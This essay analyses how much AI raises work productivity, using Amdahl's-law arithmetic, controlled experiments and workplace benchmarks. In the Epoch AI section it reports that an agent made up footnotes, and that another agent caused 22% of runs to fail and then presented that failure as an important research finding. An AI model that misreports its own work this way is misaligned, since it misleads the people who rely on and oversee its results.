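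### Perhaps the gains are small

The simplest explanation is that AI speeds up some tasks a lot but does little for the economy as a whole. Acemoglu estimates that it would add less than 0.07% a year to total factor productivity, which is too little to notice. If this is right, executives would keep forecasting gains that never arrived, while employees kept reporting that AI saved them time.

Several results from earlier sections fit this view. The Danish workers' pay and hours didn't change, and Demirer's team found that people didn't use new apps any more than before, even though far more code was written. The AI100 panel also judged that AI's benefits to the wider economy did not yet cover its costs.

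Acemoglu's particular number, however, already looks too low. If AI saves 2.2% of US working hours and all of that time becomes output, labour productivity is 2.2% higher. Anthropic multiplies labour productivity gains by 0.6 to convert them into total factor productivity, which gives 1.3%. That is twice the 0.66% Acemoglu set as the maximum for a decade, and ChatGPT launched less than four years ago. The gain would fall to 0.66% if workers wasted half the saved time or reported twice as much as they really saved. Either is possible, and programmers in METR's 2025 trial did badly misjudge their own speed, but for Acemoglu's number to hold, the gain would also have to stop growing.

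A gain of 1% or 2% so far is small, and it fits what executives say better than a large hidden boom would. Most firms use little AI, and this slow adoption, together with modest savings per worker, is enough to explain why the national figures look ordinary.

Yotzov and colleagues plan to repeat their survey twice a year. If adoption has been the main obstacle, the average gain that executives report should rise steadily towards 1.4% by the end of 2028. If reorganisation matters more, most firms should still report no gain while a growing minority report large ones. If AI's benefits are as small as Acemoglu thinks, the average should stay close to today's 0.29% even as people use AI for many more hours a week.

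## Do better models bring larger gains at work?

Most jobs mix tasks that AI speeds up with tasks that it leaves alone. If a share a of the work becomes k times as fast, the speed of the whole job is multiplied by

1 / ((1 − a) + a/k)

Computer engineers know this formula as Amdahl's law. The term 1 − a is the time that stays the same, and a/k is the time the rest of the work takes with AI.

Suppose someone works 40 hours a week and can use AI for 40% of that time, or 16 hours. If AI makes that work twice as fast, the whole job gets done 1.25 times as fast. If AI makes it ten times as fast, the whole job gets done 1.56 times as fast. Even if AI did the work instantly, the other 24 hours would remain, so the whole job could get done at most 1.67 times as fast. Any further gain would have to come from using AI for more of the week.

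The table compares the two kinds of improvement. On the left, AI gets faster at the same 40% of the job. On the right, it stays ten times as fast but helps with a growing share of the job.

| Speed on 40% of the job | Speed of the whole job | Share of the job done ten times as fast | Speed of the whole job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.25 | 40% | 1.56 |
| 4 times | 1.43 | 60% | 2.17 |
| 8 times | 1.54 | 80% | 3.57 |
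| 16 times | 1.60 | 100% | 10 |

On the left, the first doubling of speed saves eight hours a week, and the next three save four, two and one. On the right, each extra fifth of the job saves the same 7.2 hours, but this is a growing share of the working hours that remain. Better models therefore have diminishing returns at work if they only do the same tasks faster, but can have increasing returns if they take on more tasks.

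The tasks people use AI for still seem to take up a small share of the average worker's time. If the 2.2% of US working hours that AI saves comes from cutting the time spent on those tasks by a third, they account for only 6.6% of working hours.

### The same task with a better model

Two experiments by Merali come closest to measuring how k changes as models improve. In the first, in 2024, Merali had 300 professional translators work from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic, and randomly gave each of them one of 13 language models or none. Each translated one text without AI, to measure their skill, and then five more that took about ten minutes each.

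Translators who used any of the models took 31% less time than those who used none. Each tenfold increase in a model's training compute cut the time by 12.3% and raised the grade by a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. It also raised earnings per minute, which included a bonus for high grades, by 16.1%.

Each tenfold increase in compute saved slower translators 21.1% of their time, compared with 4.9% for those who had been faster than the median on the first text. These percentages exaggerate the difference somewhat, because Merali seems to have divided both savings, about 90 and 21 seconds, by the same average time. But the slower translators still saved more than four times as many seconds, so a company whose translators are already fast would have much less reason to pay for a better model.

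In the second experiment, with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, each tenfold increase in compute reduced the time taken by 6.3%, about half the effect in the first experiment. This estimate is imprecise enough that the true effect could be zero. The estimated time saving of 8% per year of model progress is more certain.

The saving also depended on the kind of task. On analysis and writing, Merali found that each year of progress cut the time by 10.7%. On tasks with several steps and outside tools, such as making a project schedule in a spreadsheet and emailing it, the reduction was 4.8%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Having any model at all also raised earnings less on these tasks, by $0.34 a minute compared with $1.58 for analysis and writing.

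The formula suggests that Merali's result for multi-step tasks was weak because participants used the models through a chat window. They had to operate the spreadsheet and send the email themselves, however good the model was. Current agents can do those steps. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. In METR's November pilot, where the models could act as agents, people with the newer of two Claude models worked 1.8 times as fast as people with the older one. Merali's result is therefore better evidence about chat windows than about the agents that many programmers use today.

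Both of Merali's experiments also fixed the tasks in advance, so they could measure how much faster people did those tasks, but not whether a better model would lead people to use AI for new ones.

### Why better answers didn't become better work

For the analysis and writing tasks, Merali also graded what the models produced by themselves. The models' grades rose by about half a point with each tenfold increase in compute, and the best models averaged above 6 out of 7. People averaged 3.5 without AI and about 4.35 with it, whether their model was weak or strong.

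People using the weaker models improved on the models' answers, which alone would have scored about 3.3 to 3.7. But people using the strongest models produced work that scored 4.35, when the models' answers alone would have scored 5 or 6.

Merali's suggestion that users stop once the work is good enough does not fit well with how they were paid. A grade of 5 or higher doubled the fee from $15 to $30, so many people with a top model could have earned more by submitting its answer unchanged. They may not have been able to tell that its answer was better than their own version, or they may have asked the model for help with only part of the task. Translators produced better work with better models, perhaps because a translated sentence is easier to judge than a business report.

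If people can't recognise better work, a company could buy a stronger model and get no improvement in quality. To benefit, it would have to change who checks the work, or check less. Checking less is risky unless the model is reliable.

### A forecast above its own ceiling

The bottleneck formula is also a problem for Merali's forecast that AI could raise US productivity by about 20% over a decade. Merali multiplies the 19.9% of tasks that AI can affect by labour's 57% share of their cost and by an average productivity gain of 175% on those tasks.

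The third number doesn't belong in the multiplication. Acemoglu's method, which Merali follows, uses the share of costs that AI saves, which can't exceed 100%. A worker who becomes 175% more productive works 2.75 times as fast, which saves 64% of the time. The first two numbers give a value of 11.3% for a. With k at 2.75, the formula gives a gain of about 8%. Even if AI did all of this work for free, the gain would be only 13%.

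A 20% gain is still possible, but only if AI affects a larger share of work or the economy shifts strongly towards the tasks that AI speeds up. The corrected 8% is about twelve times Acemoglu's own estimate.

### Can AI take over whole tasks?

Workers who still have to supervise a model at every step save only some of the time a task takes. They can save nearly all of it only if they can hand the task over. Epoch AI has tested this on its own work.

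In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), the researcher Anson Ho describes giving the best available agents three tasks from his job in February 2026: rebuilding an interactive website for an economic model, writing a newsletter article and publishing a finished article online. They failed at all three. The website worked, but many of its predictions were wrong. After two rounds of comments, the newsletter article still had so many small errors that Ho would rather have started again. The agent that tried to publish the finished article copied the main text correctly but made up the footnotes.

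*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a second, larger attempt, which tested models on regular tasks such as graphic design and planning research projects. Six models tried 11 tasks with about as much background information as a new employee would get, according to Mantell and Stewart in an October 2026 issue of *The Epoch Brief*. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, one attempt per task and no human help. The best performers, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Epoch AI would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision if an employee had submitted it. Hong later tested newer models, which didn't meet the standard either.

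The models did best on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worse on judgement. For example, in a pilot experiment, Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

A model that scores 65% may be less than two-thirds of the way to doing the job, because the criteria it misses are often the harder ones. The time saved also isn't proportional to the score. Suppose a report takes a person ten hours. Checking a model's draft takes two hours, and fixing it takes one hour for every 10% of the criteria it misses. A draft that meets 20% of the criteria then saves nothing, since checking and fixing it also take ten hours. A 65% draft leaves five and a half hours of work, an 80% draft leaves four, and a 95% draft leaves two and a half. If the model then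 becomes so reliable that nobody has to check its reports, the last five points save the remaining two and a half hours, compared with one and a half for the previous fifteen.

Epoch AI dropped basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 usually makes an acceptable chart on the first try. The team now partly automates that step. Hong and colleagues expect much larger economic effects as more tasks can be automated this way.

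That seems right, but each task is only a small part of a job. By the formula, handing over a task that takes 2% of the week makes the whole job only 2% faster, even though the task now takes no time. Ho also expects the bottleneck to move. If Claude becomes better than Epoch AI's staff at preparing questions for a podcast, someone will still have to ask good follow-up questions during the recording.

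### What other tests of real work show

Tests that look equally realistic can give very different results. GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark, uses tasks from a wide range of US occupations, and Epoch AI notes that GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on it. The Remote Labor Index uses 240 freelance projects. According to a reader's comment under Hong and colleagues' article, the best result on it was 2.5% of projects completed, and GPT-5 completed 1.7%. Nearly half of the failures were finished but fell below a professional standard, and more than a third were incomplete or unusable files.

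Current models would surely score higher than those old ones. But GPT-5.2 came out only a few months after GPT-5, so progress between the two can hardly explain the whole difference. Ho's explanation is that benchmark tasks have to be neat and self-contained for researchers to score them quickly. A freelance client is more likely to send unclear instructions and expect a complete product.

Models still score far below the maximum on newer tests. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes 206 hard tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance. The best score rose from 12% when the test came out on 1 November to 19.3% within four weeks, after OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Safety filters blocked some models from doing certain biology and cybersecurity tasks, so those models' scores understate what they could do without the filters.

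Models can differ greatly in how well they handle long jobs. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports on a test in which agents worked through a nine-hour day with changing duties and company rules. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, but 13 of the 18 models completed less than 20%. Those 13 would be of little use to an employer as unsupervised assistants, while Fable might be worth trying.

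Research projects remain much harder. Owen and Bye (*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, 2026) tested whether agents could invent a training method as good as one people had recently published. The agents' best attempts achieved 15% of the published method's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

### Are current models good enough?

Many people may not need a better language model than the one they have. In *When will language models be good enough?*, Raffel (2026) compares language models to passenger aircraft. In the 1960s, after years of aircraft getting faster, Boeing gave priority to a supersonic airliner over the 747. Sixty years later, most airliners still resemble the 747, because halving the time of an Atlantic crossing wasn't worth the extra cost and noise.

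Raffel wonders whether the same will happen to language models, as training costs keep rising and smaller models become good enough for many uses. He asks whether a model needs to be able to settle famous mathematical conjectures to suggest a taco recipe. He also cites the programmer Simon Willison, who asked one of the Fable models to fix a small display bug. The model built a system for running the app and taking screenshots before it changed two lines of code. Raffel thinks a weaker model with suitable tools would have done better.

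Some people who follow the newest models closely partly agree. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) considers Fable 5.2 no better than the cheaper Opus 5.5 for most purposes, but recommends Fable 5.2 for difficult, complex or long tasks. Kan and colleagues write that Fable 5.2 is already not worth its price for many tasks.

The aircraft comparison works well for tasks that models already do properly. As on the left side of the table, if a seven-hour flight is part of a twelve-hour door-to-door journey, halving the flight time makes the journey only 1.4 times as fast. But a better model can also do work that the old one couldn't, whereas a faster aircraft mostly goes to the same airports. A closer comparison would be an aircraft that is no faster but can land in places that had no flights before.

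Raffel's argument also depends on price. The cost of a given level of performance has been falling quickly, so a buyer with simple needs can wait and get today's best performance cheaply. This makes it harder for a company to sell its most expensive model to everyone, but that matters less if enough customers have problems that only the best model can solve.

### Work that people didn't delegate before

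Programmers seem to give better models harder work. *Better AI models enable more ambitious work*, by Melas-Kyriazi, describes a study by Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago and the company behind the Cursor code editor. They followed developers at 500 companies from July 2025 to March 2026, a period that included the release of two much stronger models, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2.

By the end, the average developer was sending the AI 44% more messages a week. Simple requests grew by 22% and complex ones by 68%. At first, developers used the better models for more work of the same difficulty. They took on harder tasks only after four to six weeks, possibly because they needed time to learn what the models could do.

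If that delay is typical, a study that ends soon after a release will miss part of the benefit, and an hour-long experiment like Merali's will miss it entirely.

The study has clear weaknesses as evidence of larger gains. Cursor sells the product, and there was no comparison group without the new models, so some of the growth might have happened anyway. The study also counted messages, not useful results. Requests about documentation grew by 62% and code review by 51%, but those about the appearance of apps grew by only 15%. Melas-Kyriazi suggests that developers have more code to explain and check because AI writes so much of it. If so, part of the new demand comes from work that AI created, like the extra reviews that have kept finished software from growing as fast as code.

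How much more work models can take on depends on the job. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, thinks that Fable 5.2 is close to matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but points out that using a computer is only one of many tasks in most jobs. A nurse who spends a quarter of each shift on records could become at most a third more productive, even with a perfect model. A data analyst who spends nine-tenths of the week at a screen could become up to ten times as productive, but only about 1.8 times if the model can handle just half of the screen work.
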